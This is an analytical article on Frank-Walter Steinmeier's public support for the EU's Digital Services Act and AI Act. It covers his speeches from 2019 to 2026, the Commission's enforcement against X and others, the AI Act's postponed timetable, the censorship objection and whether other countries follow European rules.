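# Frank-Walter Steinmeier's support for European digital and AI regulation

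## The president's office and the two European laws

Frank-Walter Steinmeier has been Federal President of Germany, its head of state, since March 2017. As president, he has publicly backed the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which sets duties for online services, and its AI Act of 2024, which regulates artificial intelligence systems according to their risk. He did not draft or vote on either law, and he has no part in enforcing them. How much his support matters depends partly on his office and partly on the laws, which are still changing.

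Steinmeier, a lawyer and Social Democrat, ran the chancellery under Gerhard Schröder from 1999 to 2005 and was foreign minister under Angela Merkel from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2017. He ran against Merkel for chancellor in 2009 and lost. The Federal Convention, made up of the members of the federal parliament and an equal number of state delegates, elected him president in February 2017 and re-elected him in February 2022. His second term ends on 18 March 2027, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Bundespräsidentenwahl 2027* (2026), and the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, bars a third consecutive term. The convention meets on 30 January to choose his successor. In November 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz proposed Ilse Aigner, the president of the Bavarian state parliament, as the Stuttgarter Zeitung reported in *Bundespräsident* (2026).

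The president represents the state and signs federal laws. The chancellor sets the direction of policy, leads the cabinet and answers to parliament for both.

### How the EU makes a regulation

The DSA and the AI Act are both EU regulations, which apply in every member state without national parliaments first turning them into national law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the text and sends it to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Either body can amend the proposal, and both must approve the same wording. Their negotiators usually settle the differences in closed meetings with the Commission, and the two bodies then vote on the result. The Council passes a text if at least 55% of the governments support it and together represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

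Germany has the largest population in the EU, so its vote in the Council carries the most weight. The federal government casts that vote. The Federal President has no seat in the Council and cannot veto its decisions. The presidents of the European Parliament and the Council sign the finished regulation, not the Federal President. Germany then needs an implementing law to name the authorities and set the penalties that go with the regulation, and he signs that law as he does other federal laws.

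### The Digital Services Act

The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020. Parliament and Council agreed on it on 23 April 2022, and it entered into force that November, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Digital Services Act* (2024). Its rules began to apply to the first group of very large services at the end of August 2023 and to all other services it covers on 17 February 2024. A companion regulation, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), deals with the market power of the largest digital companies.

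The DSA regulates how services deal with illegal content, while other European or national laws define what is illegal. If a post is illegal in only one country, services should as a rule remove it only there. Member states may not add stricter rules on matters the DSA covers, and it has largely replaced Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG), an earlier law on removing illegal posts from social networks.

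The duties depend on a service's type and size. Internet access providers have only a few. Companies that host other people's content must offer a way to report illegal material and must tell users why they have removed or restricted a post. Online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, must also run a complaints procedure and give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that national authorities appoint. They may not trick users with manipulative design or target children with advertisements based on profiles. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt from most of these duties.

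The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Platforms publish their user numbers at least every six months, and the European Commission designates those over the threshold as "very large". They then have four months to comply. The Commission's list, updated on 24 July 2026, ranges from YouTube, with 416.6 million users, to services close to the threshold. The Commission added WhatsApp, with 51.7 million users, in January 2026. The pornography site Stripchat fell below the threshold and lost its designation in 2025. The law professor Steve Peers notes in his overview of the DSA (2026) that the designated companies are American, Chinese and European. One of them, the fashion retailer Zalando, comes under Germany's national coordinator.

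A very large platform must assess once a year the risks arising from its design and use, including the spread of illegal content, the manipulation of elections and harm to minors. It must then take measures against the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit of both the assessment and the measures. It must let users switch off personalised recommendations. It must also keep a searchable archive of its advertisements and open data to researchers, so that outsiders can check what the company reports about itself.

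The DSA treats material that is harmful but legal, such as most disinformation, in the same way. The Commission says the law does not require anyone to delete it. In practice the law can still limit the reach of lawful posts, since a platform can lower its risk by showing them to fewer people, and the Commission judges whether the platform's measures suffice. The DSA's safeguards against this are mostly procedural. Platforms must weigh their measures against freedom of expression, and users can contest a restriction with the platform, before an out-of-court body or in court.

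National authorities supervise smaller services, while the Commission alone supervises the special duties of the very large ones. It can demand information, order access to data and algorithms, and inspect a company's premises. If it suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings, which have no deadline, and may later send preliminary findings for the company to answer. The case can end with binding promises from the company or with a decision that it has broken the law. Such a decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and periodic penalties for delay can reach 5% of average daily turnover. As a last resort, and only if a persistent breach involves crimes that threaten people's lives or safety, the Commission can start the process of asking a national court to suspend the service temporarily.

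### The fine against X

The social network X, which belongs to Elon Musk, was the first company to go through the whole procedure. The Commission opened proceedings on 18 December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed a fine of €120 million on 5 December 2025. The European Commission's *La Commissione infligge ammende per un importo di 120 milioni di EUR* (2025), its press release on the decision, gives three grounds:

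- X sold its blue checkmark, the sign of a "verified" account, to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were. The DSA does not oblige a platform to verify its users, but it forbids a platform to pretend that it has.
- X's archive of advertisements lacked basic information, such as the content of an advertisement and who had paid for it, and was slow to use.
- X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data on their own, for instance by automated copying of pages.

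None of these concerns what people say on X. The Commission is investigating illegal content and the manipulation of information in a separate part of the same case, which was unfinished when it imposed the fine. In January 2026 it opened a further investigation into X's recommendation systems and its built-in chatbot, Grok. The fine is therefore good evidence that the Commission will enforce the DSA's transparency rules against a powerful company, but weak evidence on whether the law restricts speech.

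X had 60 working days to explain how it would deal with the checkmark, and 90 to submit a plan for the advertising archive and researchers' access. The Commission accepted that plan in mid-July 2026 and called it an important step towards more transparency (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). But the board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). X now has six months to carry it out under closer supervision, so it will not be clear before early 2027 whether researchers get usable data.

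X, its parent company and Musk filed three appeals with the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. On 24 September the American government asked to join the case on their side. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice accuses the Commission of "regulatory overreach". It argues that the Commission stretched its jurisdiction to American companies with no presence in the EU, and that it treated Musk and the companies he controls as a single unit, although the law generally does not hold owners liable for what their companies do. Both arguments concern whom the Commission may fine, so the court could accept them without finding that the checkmark was honest. A Commission spokesman answered the next day that making laws to protect its citizens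 is the EU's "sovereign right", as Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

The Commission has fined Chinese-owned companies as well as American ones. It fined the marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026 and its competitor AliExpress €550 million in July, a larger fine than X's. In October it backed Temu's plan for correcting its breaches, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). Most recently, on 3 December 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, does too little against scam advertisements, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Some of these advertisements use AI-generated likenesses of public figures. Meta can still reply, and any final decision will come more than two and a half years after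 the Commission opened the proceedings in April 2024.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies uses of AI by risk and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones. It applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to organisations that use such systems in their work.

Article 5 of the Act bans using AI to manipulate people in ways that do them significant harm, or to score them on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified disadvantages. It also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, and using AI to read the emotions of employees or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person.

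"High-risk" systems, the tier below the banned ones, are legal but carry most of the Act's duties. Some are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Others stand alone and serve purposes listed in an annex to the Act, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example. Its maker must examine the training data for bias, document how the system works, make it keep logs, test its accuracy and security, and design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it. The employer who uses it must put a competent person in charge of that oversight. A maker may argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents, but this exception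 does not cover systems that profile people.

Transparency duties apply to a wider group. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) must label it. Companies whose systems generate text, images or sound must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated.

The Act also has a chapter on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Providers must document these models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Parliament and Council added this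 chapter, which was not in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. In November 2023 the German, French and Italian governments were still arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The German government accepted the compromise early in 2024.

Penalties follow the same order of severity. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. National authorities enforce most of the Act, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models.

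### The digital omnibus and the timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages, and the largest stage has been postponed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" on AI (an omnibus is a law that amends several others at once). Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates and the official reason for them, which is that companies should have technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply. That is a fair reason, because the Act requires accuracy and robustness in general terms and relies on standards to show how a maker can meet those requirements. But the delay also means that job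 applicants and borrowers wait 16 months longer for the protections meant for them.

As of December 2026 the timetable is this:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans in the original Act |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
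| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Steinmeier will have been out of office for more than eight months when the first of the high-risk duties begins.

The omnibus loosened parts of the Act but also added two banned practices. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists a ban on explicit deepfakes among the changes, along with a longer grace period for transparency and wider exemptions for smaller companies. The omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and made it easier to process personal data to detect bias. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, judges that the risk-based approach survives and that the main changes concern deadlines and supervisors' powers. A broader Digital Omnibus, which would amend the EU's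 data protection and cybersecurity laws among others, was still before the legislators in July 2026.

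## His support for the Digital Services Act and rules for platforms

Steinmeier began asking for rules for online platforms about a year and a half before the Commission proposed the DSA. On 6 May 2019, shortly before the European elections, he opened re:publica, a large conference on digital society in Berlin. He wondered why political debates online so often turn toxic and called for "democratic regulations", according to DW's *Steinmeier calls out 'toxic' social media* (2019). After all the talks and photo opportunities, he said, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube should finally take more responsibility for democracy. He considered democratising the digital sphere the most urgent task, ahead of digitising democracy. He presumably meant that letting citizens, through their parliaments, help set the rules for online debate should come before giving democracy new tools such as online petitions.

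The far-left World Socialist Web Site quoted more of the speech in order to attack it. In *German president calls for clampdown on freedom of speech*, Stern (2019) reports that Steinmeier argued that "new liberties need new rules" and that whoever opens a platform for political discussion is responsible for democracy, "whether they like it or not". He acknowledged that many rules already existed, including the NetzDG, and expected arguments over others.

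His most concrete request was that information carry a clear label showing where it comes from, above all in political advertising. He said that news feeds mix lies with reports and facts with opinions, and that this helps demagogues. Anyone who uses personal data to target political messages should have to "show their face", he said, and if the platforms did not insist on this, lawmakers might have to. The DSA later met part of this request by requiring platforms to tell users who paid for an advertisement, but it does not require a label of origin on news in general.

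### The argument from the attention business

Steinmeier gave his fullest account of why platforms need rules on 1 March 2021, at the eleventh Forum Bellevue, a public discussion series he hosts at his official residence. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for digital policy, took part. The Commission had proposed the DSA and the DMA less than three months earlier, and a mob had stormed the US Capitol in January. In *Demokratie und digitale Öffentlichkeit*, Steinmeier (2021) blamed the attack on the lie of a stolen election, which had spread through social media like a virus at a "superspreader event".

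Steinmeier began by saying that whoever has direct access to people's phones and decides what they see next has power over them, and that social networks have the most direct access of all. These networks are funded by advertising, so they need to get attention by almost any means. Their algorithms select content according to how long it will keep a user at the screen and how much tailored advertising the networks can sell in that time. Outrage, fear and anger seem to hold people best, so the algorithms learn to make each feed more exciting, even when the subject is politics, and regardless of whether the items are true.

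Steinmeier said that tabloid newspapers, like platforms, live on excitement, but that editors, a press council and competitors restrain them. A platform has none of these restraints and loses money by being moderate. He thought a market dominated by a few suppliers fails here because it creates a social evil by serving "our worst instincts", and that the enlightened answer to such evils is the rule of law, with its rules and institutions. He thought digital technology offered better chances of an open public sphere than almost any other technology. He blamed the dominant platforms for specific failures, rather than the technology itself, and called democracy the "collateral damage of the business model".

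The remark about a few suppliers is the weak point of the argument. More competition, which the DMA is meant to promote, would address a shortage of suppliers, but ten networks competing for users' time have as much reason to provoke them as one network has, and perhaps more. The argument is stronger on the harm to third parties. Users get entertainment, advertisers get an audience and platforms get paid, while everyone else has to live with the effects on public debate. Competition does not correct that harm, so it is the better reason for rules of conduct such as those in the DSA.

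Steinmeier also cited no study for the claim that outrage holds people's attention best, and he qualified it with "apparently". The claim matters because a platform that earned as much from calm content would have no reason to spread anger. The DSA's data-access rules would let researchers test the claim on the platforms themselves.

Steinmeier therefore rejected the companies' long-standing claim that regulation is the enemy of freedom, and said that preserving freedom and democracy for everyone takes rules. A year later he gave the example of volunteer local politicians who face so much online abuse that holding office becomes unbearable, while the shouting of a few drives the reasonable majority out of public debate. Rules that restrain those few can leave more people free to speak. He noted that even Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was asking for more regulation. Steinmeier said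 this might sound cynical as long as the companies did not change course, but that one should take them at their word.

### A joint answer with the United States

In 2021 Steinmeier saw platform rules as a joint task for Europe and the United States, not as a European project directed at America. Joe Biden had just become president and was planning a summit for democracy, and Vestager had offered the United States a joint approach. Steinmeier spoke of a "historic chance" to find free and democratic answers together. He said only Europe and America would look for such answers, because complete control of the internet had become a feature of authoritarian rule in Russia and China. He said they should offer a democratic alternative to this "model of digital dictatorship", as a first step towards a kind of global agreement.

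He knew that Americans and Europeans differed on free speech, data protection and the regulation of business, but he thought they were converging. In his view, Americans no longer argued only for unlimited freedom and profit, and European concerns now went beyond market dominance. He based this view on one moment in American politics, a few weeks after a change of government, and he offered it as a hope.

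He ended the speech with a long list of open questions. How far should platforms be liable for what their users post? How much can the companies' own rules achieve, and how much law and supervision is needed? Should targeted political advertising be transparent, or banned? Can commercial platforms put democratic principles into practice at all? The DSA has since settled some of these questions. It keeps the older EU rule that a company hosting other people's content is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, provided it acts quickly after finding out. It also bans advertising that targets people using profiles of their political opinions.

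Steinmeier also raised the harder question of how to control "harmful content", by which he meant legal material that damages democracy when people repeat it millions of times, such as the stolen-election lie. He took for granted that this grey area needed controlling. He listed temporary or permanent deletion, blocked accounts, warning labels and checks by other users, as on Wikipedia, as possible means. He did not choose between these measures, which differ greatly in how far they restrict speech.

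### The endorsement of February 2022

On 7 February 2022, Steinmeier received the results of "Ethics of Digitalisation", an international research project that he had helped to start. In his speech, *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier bei der Ergebnispräsentation* (Steinmeier, 2022), he was glad that "very concrete, fundamental laws" were on their way with the DSA and the DMA. He endorsed the laws only in that sentence, which mentions no specific article, duty or penalty.

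Steinmeier praised the DSA while Parliament and Council were still negotiating the draft. His praise is evidence that he supported European legislation on platforms, but not that he supported any particular rule in it, such as the duty to reduce risks to elections or the size of the fines.

Elsewhere in the speech, he qualified his support slightly. He repeated the phrase about collateral damage, but also blamed poor digital education and the way society deals with people who use digital means to attack democracy. He said it would be even better if the large platforms met their responsibility voluntarily.

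### X and the break with Washington

Steinmeier later spoke more sharply and treated the United States as part of the problem. On 27 December 2024, he dissolved the Bundestag, the federal parliament, after Olaf Scholz's coalition had collapsed. Elon Musk had endorsed the far-right party AfD on X a week earlier. Steinmeier warned that outside influence is "a danger to democracy", whether it is covert, as it apparently was in Romania's recent elections, or "open and blatant", as on X, according to NDTV's *German President Dissolves Parliament For February 23 Snap Elections* (2024).

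Brussels Signal (2024) reported that he had branded X itself a potential threat to democracy, but the sentence it quoted named outside influence as the danger and X as the place where people exercised it. His remark still has a weakness, because it put secret and open influence side by side without saying what should follow in either case. Secret manipulation deceives voters about who is speaking to them, whereas a foreign billionaire who openly recommends a party is expressing a lawful opinion. The DSA gives no ground for deleting that opinion, although it does oblige X to examine whether its own systems distort elections, for instance by pushing the owner's posts.

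He was clearer when he opened the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, nine days before the election. In *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier bei der Münchner Sicherheitskonferenz*, Steinmeier (2025) said that Europeans naturally demand that technology companies obey European law like everyone else, "whether they are called TikTok, X or something else". He said Europe would not let platforms destroy its democratic societies or seriously harm its children. He still named Russia and China as adversaries in the digital sphere, but he added an unprecedented concentration of technological, financial and political power in the United States, where "a small entrepreneurial elite" could rewrite much of the rulebook of liberal democracies. Four years earlier he had wanted to write that rulebook with Washington, but he now said that the new American government had a very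 different view of the world, with no regard for established rules, and that Europeans would have to accept this and deal with it.

Later that day, at the same conference, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, accused Europe of digital censorship. Steinmeier's demand was therefore not a reply to Vance, but it shows his position on the issue.

He returned to the subject on 9 November 2025 in a speech mostly about extremism, *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier bei einer Matinee zum 9. November* (2025). This time he dropped the "apparently" he had used in 2021. He said we have long known that algorithms promote outrage, stir up fear and anger, radicalise people and tempt them to violence. "What are we actually waiting for?" he asked. He wanted a quick end to the debate about protecting young people from social media, along with effective rules and "intelligent tools" that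 bring people together. He did not mention the DSA, which had applied in full for almost 21 months, so it is hard to tell whether he thought the law too weak or its enforcement too slow. The Commission fined X less than a month after the speech.

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced entry bans on five people, including Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who run HateAid, a Berlin organisation that advises victims of online abuse and helps to pay for their lawsuits. HateAid (2025) wrote that both had campaigned for users' rights and for putting the DSA into practice, which the American government calls censorship. Steinmeier had presented von Hodenberg with the Federal Order of Merit on 1 October, according to a photo caption in Public, an American site that also makes the censorship charge. HateAid's German statement says she accepted it on behalf of the organisation.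 The award is good evidence that Steinmeier values HateAid's work, but it was not a judgement on the DSA itself.

Ministers and the Commission responded publicly to the bans, but Steinmeier seems to have made no prominent statement of his own. Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig said that Washington does not decide the rules for the digital sphere in Germany and Europe (dpa, *Federal Government: US sanctions against HateAid unacceptable*, 2025). At re:publica in May 2026, where Steinmeier had spoken seven years earlier, HateAid's directors called for alliances with states inside and outside Europe to make the internet more democratic (HateAid, *re:publica 2026*, 2026).

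### Gamescom, August 2026

Steinmeier named the DSA again on 27 August 2026, when he opened the congress of Gamescom, the video games fair in Cologne. In *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier zur Eröffnung des Gamescom Congress*, Steinmeier (2026) said that with rules like those of the DSA and the planned Digital Fairness Act, an EU consumer law, Europe was "in principle on a right path". He acknowledged that people were still arguing about the content of the rules, and again he cited no provision. He said Europe should continue on this path confidently, including towards providers from outside Europe. He also said that endangering people, or tempting them to turn against democracy, must never give a company a competitive advantage because of where it is based.

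Steinmeier did not mention the American bans or the case against X. He said that the games industry's own commitment matters even more than legal enforcement. This is milder than his language about social networks in 2021, perhaps partly out of politeness to his hosts. But he also said that games companies had accepted their responsibility, whereas in 2021 he had accused the big platforms of resisting theirs for years.

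He also went further than the DSA by asking for clear rules to prevent the spread of "extremist and anti-democratic content" in games. German law punishes some of this content, such as incitement to hatred, but much anti-democratic opinion is legal and remains so under the DSA. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German authority that coordinates the DSA, was meanwhile concerned with procedure. In June it had opened an inquiry into how Valve, which owns the games platform Steam, checks reported content, documents its decisions and handles complaints, according to Stegmüller (2026), in *Steam*.

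### The censorship objection

Critics of the DSA, including Vance, Musk, Republicans in the US Congress and the AfD, say that it lets officials suppress lawful opinions. The AfD wants to abolish the law. The same criticism also comes from the left. Stern interpreted the 2019 re:publica speech as a call for censorship, although the passages he quotes on political advertising are requests for labels and named senders, and labelling a message does not remove it.

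Even if no official orders deletions, a company that faces a heavy fine and must reduce "risks" that the law describes only broadly may hide or remove lawful posts to be safe. If it applies the same rules worldwide, this will affect Americans too. This is why Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee speak of "global censorship".

Matthias Kettemann and Wolfgang Schulz of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin defend the Digital Services Act in *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026). Schulz has a connection to Steinmeier, who in 2022 received the results of an ethics project Schulz coordinated. They begin by defining censorship in German law as state control of media before publication, which the Basic Law forbids. The definition is correct but does little to answer the critics, who worry about what companies delete after publication under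 pressure from the state.

Their reply based on the text of the law is better. "Trusted flaggers" can report a post but cannot remove it. The platform has to check the report and make its own decision, which the user can contest. Platforms were deleting posts long before the DSA, often without explanation, and a user whose post is deleted arbitrarily is now better protected than before. A ban on state censorship alone would not protect that user from a private company.

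Kettemann and Schulz also concede part of the objection, that platforms delete too much and that any legal framework encourages this if it punishes them more severely for missing an illegal post than for wrongly deleting a legal one. They worry that companies, auditors and authorities will decide among themselves which risks in public debate are acceptable. At one point they do not clearly separate legal from illegal speech, because they list disinformation among the limits of freedom of expression, although most disinformation is legal.

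As a remedy, they propose that regulators treat careless deletion as a risk in its own right, which would require staff. According to Moraht (2026), in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises more and more digital laws and now has far fewer staff than it is calculated to need, but the federal government plans no further posts there for services and platforms. The article appeared the day before Steinmeier's speech at Gamescom, in which he did not raise the subject. The shortage matters most for the smaller services, which the Commission does not supervise.

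Platforms already choose what each user sees, and they do so to sell advertising. Steinmeier's argument about this attention business is a good answer to one version of the censorship charge, in which some critics write as if a platform were a neutral space until the state regulates it. A rule that lets users switch off personalised recommendations, or makes a company open its data to researchers, limits the platform's power without favouring any opinion. His argument supports rules of this kind best, because his objection is to how platforms select content.

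It does not specify which lawful opinions are dangerous or who should decide. Yet his examples of harm are often opinions and claims, from the stolen-election lie to "anti-democratic content" in games. Stern complained in 2019 that Steinmeier had not said what he meant by "agitation", and that criticism is fair. If the stolen-election lie spread again, a very large platform could leave it up, label it, show it to fewer people or delete it under its own rules, and could try to defend any of these choices under the DSA. Steinmeier does not say in any of these speeches which he would want.

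## His support for the EU AI Act and a European standard

Steinmeier's support for the AI Act, like his support for the DSA, consists of a few sentences in a longer speech. He gave the speech on 10 July 2024 at the Forum Bellevue, where his guests were Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the encrypted messenger Signal. He also said there that Europe could set standards for the whole world if it wrote good rules for AI.

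In *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier beim „Forum Bellevue“*, Steinmeier (2024) called the AI Act extensive and said that Europe had taken responsibility "very quickly". He said that Europeans do not dodge urgent questions, and that their answers, though not final, show what kind of future they want to live in and that "the law applies" in Europe. He did not name any particular ban, duty or penalty.

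The Council had approved the Act seven weeks earlier, and the EU published it in its Official Journal two days after the speech. Steinmeier was therefore praising a finished text, which makes this a firmer endorsement than the one he gave the DSA in 2022, when it was still a draft.

Steinmeier's phrase "very quickly" is fair if the EU is compared with other large democracies, none of which had a comparable law. But more than three years had passed since the Commission's proposal, and ChatGPT had appeared about halfway through that period. The EU later had to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems. Steinmeier had said that the answers were not final, so his praise does not commit him to the original dates.

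He had asked for something like the Act a year before. In *Rede von Bundespräsident Dr. Frank-Walter Steinmeier vor den Mitgliedern des Ordens*, Steinmeier (2023) told an audience of scholars and artists that AI needed an ethical and legal framework with effective standards and oversight bodies. He said people must be able to check any decision to which AI contributes, and that it was perhaps time for a kind of watermark on AI-generated images and texts. He did not mention the AI Act, although the European Parliament settled its negotiating position on it only three days later. The finished Act partly meets each request. It requires logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, and it requires AI-generated output to be marked.

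Steinmeier saw law as only one of the remedies. Bloomberg's *German President Steinmeier Warns of AI’s Risk to Democracies* led with his call for better digital literacy, which reflects the speech well. In 2024 he approvingly quoted Ressa's proposal of education in the long term, laws in the medium term and cooperation in the short term.

### The argument for a European standard

Steinmeier did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it has four steps:

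1. People can still shape how AI develops and what they use it for.
2. Democratic societies should do this, and should not leave it to companies, markets or autocrats.
3. If Europe gives AI a framework that serves both individuals and the common good, it can set standards worldwide.
4. Those standards may strengthen trust in the technology.

He illustrated the first step with Gutenberg, who wanted to sell printed matter in bulk and ended up helping make the Reformation possible. Steinmeier said societies can rarely undo an invention, but they can try to understand its effects and prepare for them. He thought people were not at the mercy of AI. That claim requires only that political choices make some difference to how people use AI, and they clearly do.

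Steinmeier had given the reason for the second step in 2023, when he argued that nobody has elected AI or the companies that run it. An algorithm might offer good or even just decisions, he said, but it cannot take responsibility for them or make them legitimate. His argument is about authority, so it would hold even if AI made better decisions than governments. It is a good reason for elected bodies to make the rules, but it does not settle what the rules should be or whether those bodies should sit in Brussels, in the national capitals or in a new global organisation.

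The third step most needs evidence, and Steinmeier stated it with confidence. If Europe shaped the framework well, he said, "we will be able to set standards worldwide". He qualified only the gain in trust with "perhaps". He added that it would not be the first time and gave the AI Act as his example. But the Act was not yet in force, so it could hardly have set a world standard. The EU's data protection law would have been a better precedent, because several other countries had already imitated it.

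### "Made in Europe"

Steinmeier was convinced that "made in Europe" could become a seal of quality, a middle way between "pure data capitalism" and autocratic surveillance. The German Federal Government had set out a similar idea in the key points of its AI strategy in July 2018, which aimed to make "AI made in Germany" a globally recognised quality mark. Steinmeier applied the idea to Europe and tied it more closely to law.

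In 2021 Steinmeier hoped that Europe and the United States would together offer an alternative to digital dictatorship. But in 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, he described a separate European way. The break with Washington in his 2025 Munich speech was therefore less sudden than it looks.

Using "Made in Europe" as a seal of quality raises a practical difficulty, because the AI Act certifies compliance, not origin. Makers of high-risk systems will have to put the CE mark on them, which toys and electrical goods also carry. An American or Chinese company can earn that mark on the same terms as a German one. If the rules make a product trustworthy, buyers have no particular reason to care whether it comes from Europe. The label could still help European companies if they learned to meet the rules sooner or more cheaply than their competitors.

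Of the two models Steinmeier rejected, the Act restricts autocratic surveillance much more than data capitalism. It bans some surveillance tools, such as harmful social scoring, but companies may still collect personal data and earn money from it as far as data protection law allows.

On the subject of trust, Steinmeier returned to his 2019 request for a label showing where information comes from. He also mentioned proposals for a public-service European media platform that would make Europeans less dependent on American or Chinese algorithms. He did not endorse the idea, but noted that it was more than ten years old and left his guests to judge whether it was realistic.

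Such a platform would give users somewhere else to go, which regulation cannot do. The main obstacle is attracting those users. If outrage holds people's attention best, as in his own account of the attention business, a public platform that does not provoke users will struggle to draw them from platforms that do.

### Do other countries follow European rules?

In 2012, the law professor Anu Bradford named the spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". It can happen when companies follow EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product costs less than making several, or when foreign governments copy the rules into their own laws.

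In Bradford's account, the first way requires a large market, strict rules and the capacity to enforce them. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules by moving elsewhere, and the product must be hard to split into regional versions. Trust is not one of these conditions, so a company that needs Europe's 450 million customers will comply whether or not it thinks the rules are good. Europe might therefore set a world standard with bad rules or fail to set one with good rules, which weakens the link Steinmeier made between the quality of the framework and its reach.

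The last condition is the doubtful one for AI. Training a large model is so expensive that a company will usually do it once for all markets, so duties to test a model before release tend to benefit users everywhere. But a company can easily limit to Europe a notice telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. In a 2022 study, while the Act was still a draft, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of it to spread, especially through the high-risk systems of large American companies. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, writing the same year, expected a more limited effect. He thought the rules would spread with international platforms and AI in regulated products, but much less with software that a company adapts to local customers.

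Companies' actions since then partly fit both forecasts. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. xAI, Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. The code asks for risk assessments that several of these companies had already begun on their own, so the companies also had some influence on Brussels. Meta had also shown that a company can treat the EU as a separate market. A week after Steinmeier's speech, it said it would withhold its next model for text and images from the EU, where it was in dispute with regulators over training on users' data.

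Governments have followed the EU in some respects and turned away from it in others:

- South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024, which took effect in January 2026. It has a category of "high-impact" systems much like the EU's high-risk ones, but no list of banned practices, and its highest fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000.
- Vietnam passed a law with risk classes in December 2025.
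- Japan chose a law in May 2025 that promotes AI and contains no fines.
- Canada's bill on high-impact systems lapsed in January 2025 when parliament's session ended.
- In the United States, California obliged the largest developers in September 2025 to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which resembles the EU's duties for the most powerful models. Three months later President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

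The EU's practice of sorting AI by risk has thus spread more widely than its penalties. South Korea's law took effect before the comparable EU duties. Companies have little reason to adopt those duties worldwide before they must follow them in Europe, so the postponement also delays the best test of the Brussels effect.

The Vietnamese case is also awkward for Steinmeier because Vietnam is a one-party state and could adopt the idea of risk classes without adopting democracy. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu warned of a similar problem in 2024. They argued that the AI Act is built largely like a product safety law, so its technique may spread without the protection of fundamental rights that surrounds it in the EU. Steinmeier wants the standard to be democratic as well as European, but much of that depends on courts, a free press and parliaments, which a country does not gain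 by copying the Act.

This evidence suggests that Europe can influence rules elsewhere, but not that it can set them. Steinmeier's claim might still come true after 2027, but events since his speech have not supported it.

### Ethics and innovation

In his 2022 speech on the ethics of digitalisation, Steinmeier responded to critics who had asked why he was organising global debates about ethics and not attending to Germany's own capacity for digital innovation. He conceded that German and European companies often lagged behind in the data economy and that the state had much to catch up on, from schools to health offices. He also said that German industry was strong in digital manufacturing and microelectronics. But such comparisons mattered less to him than the supposed choice between debating ethics and building digital capacity, which he thought was a false one.

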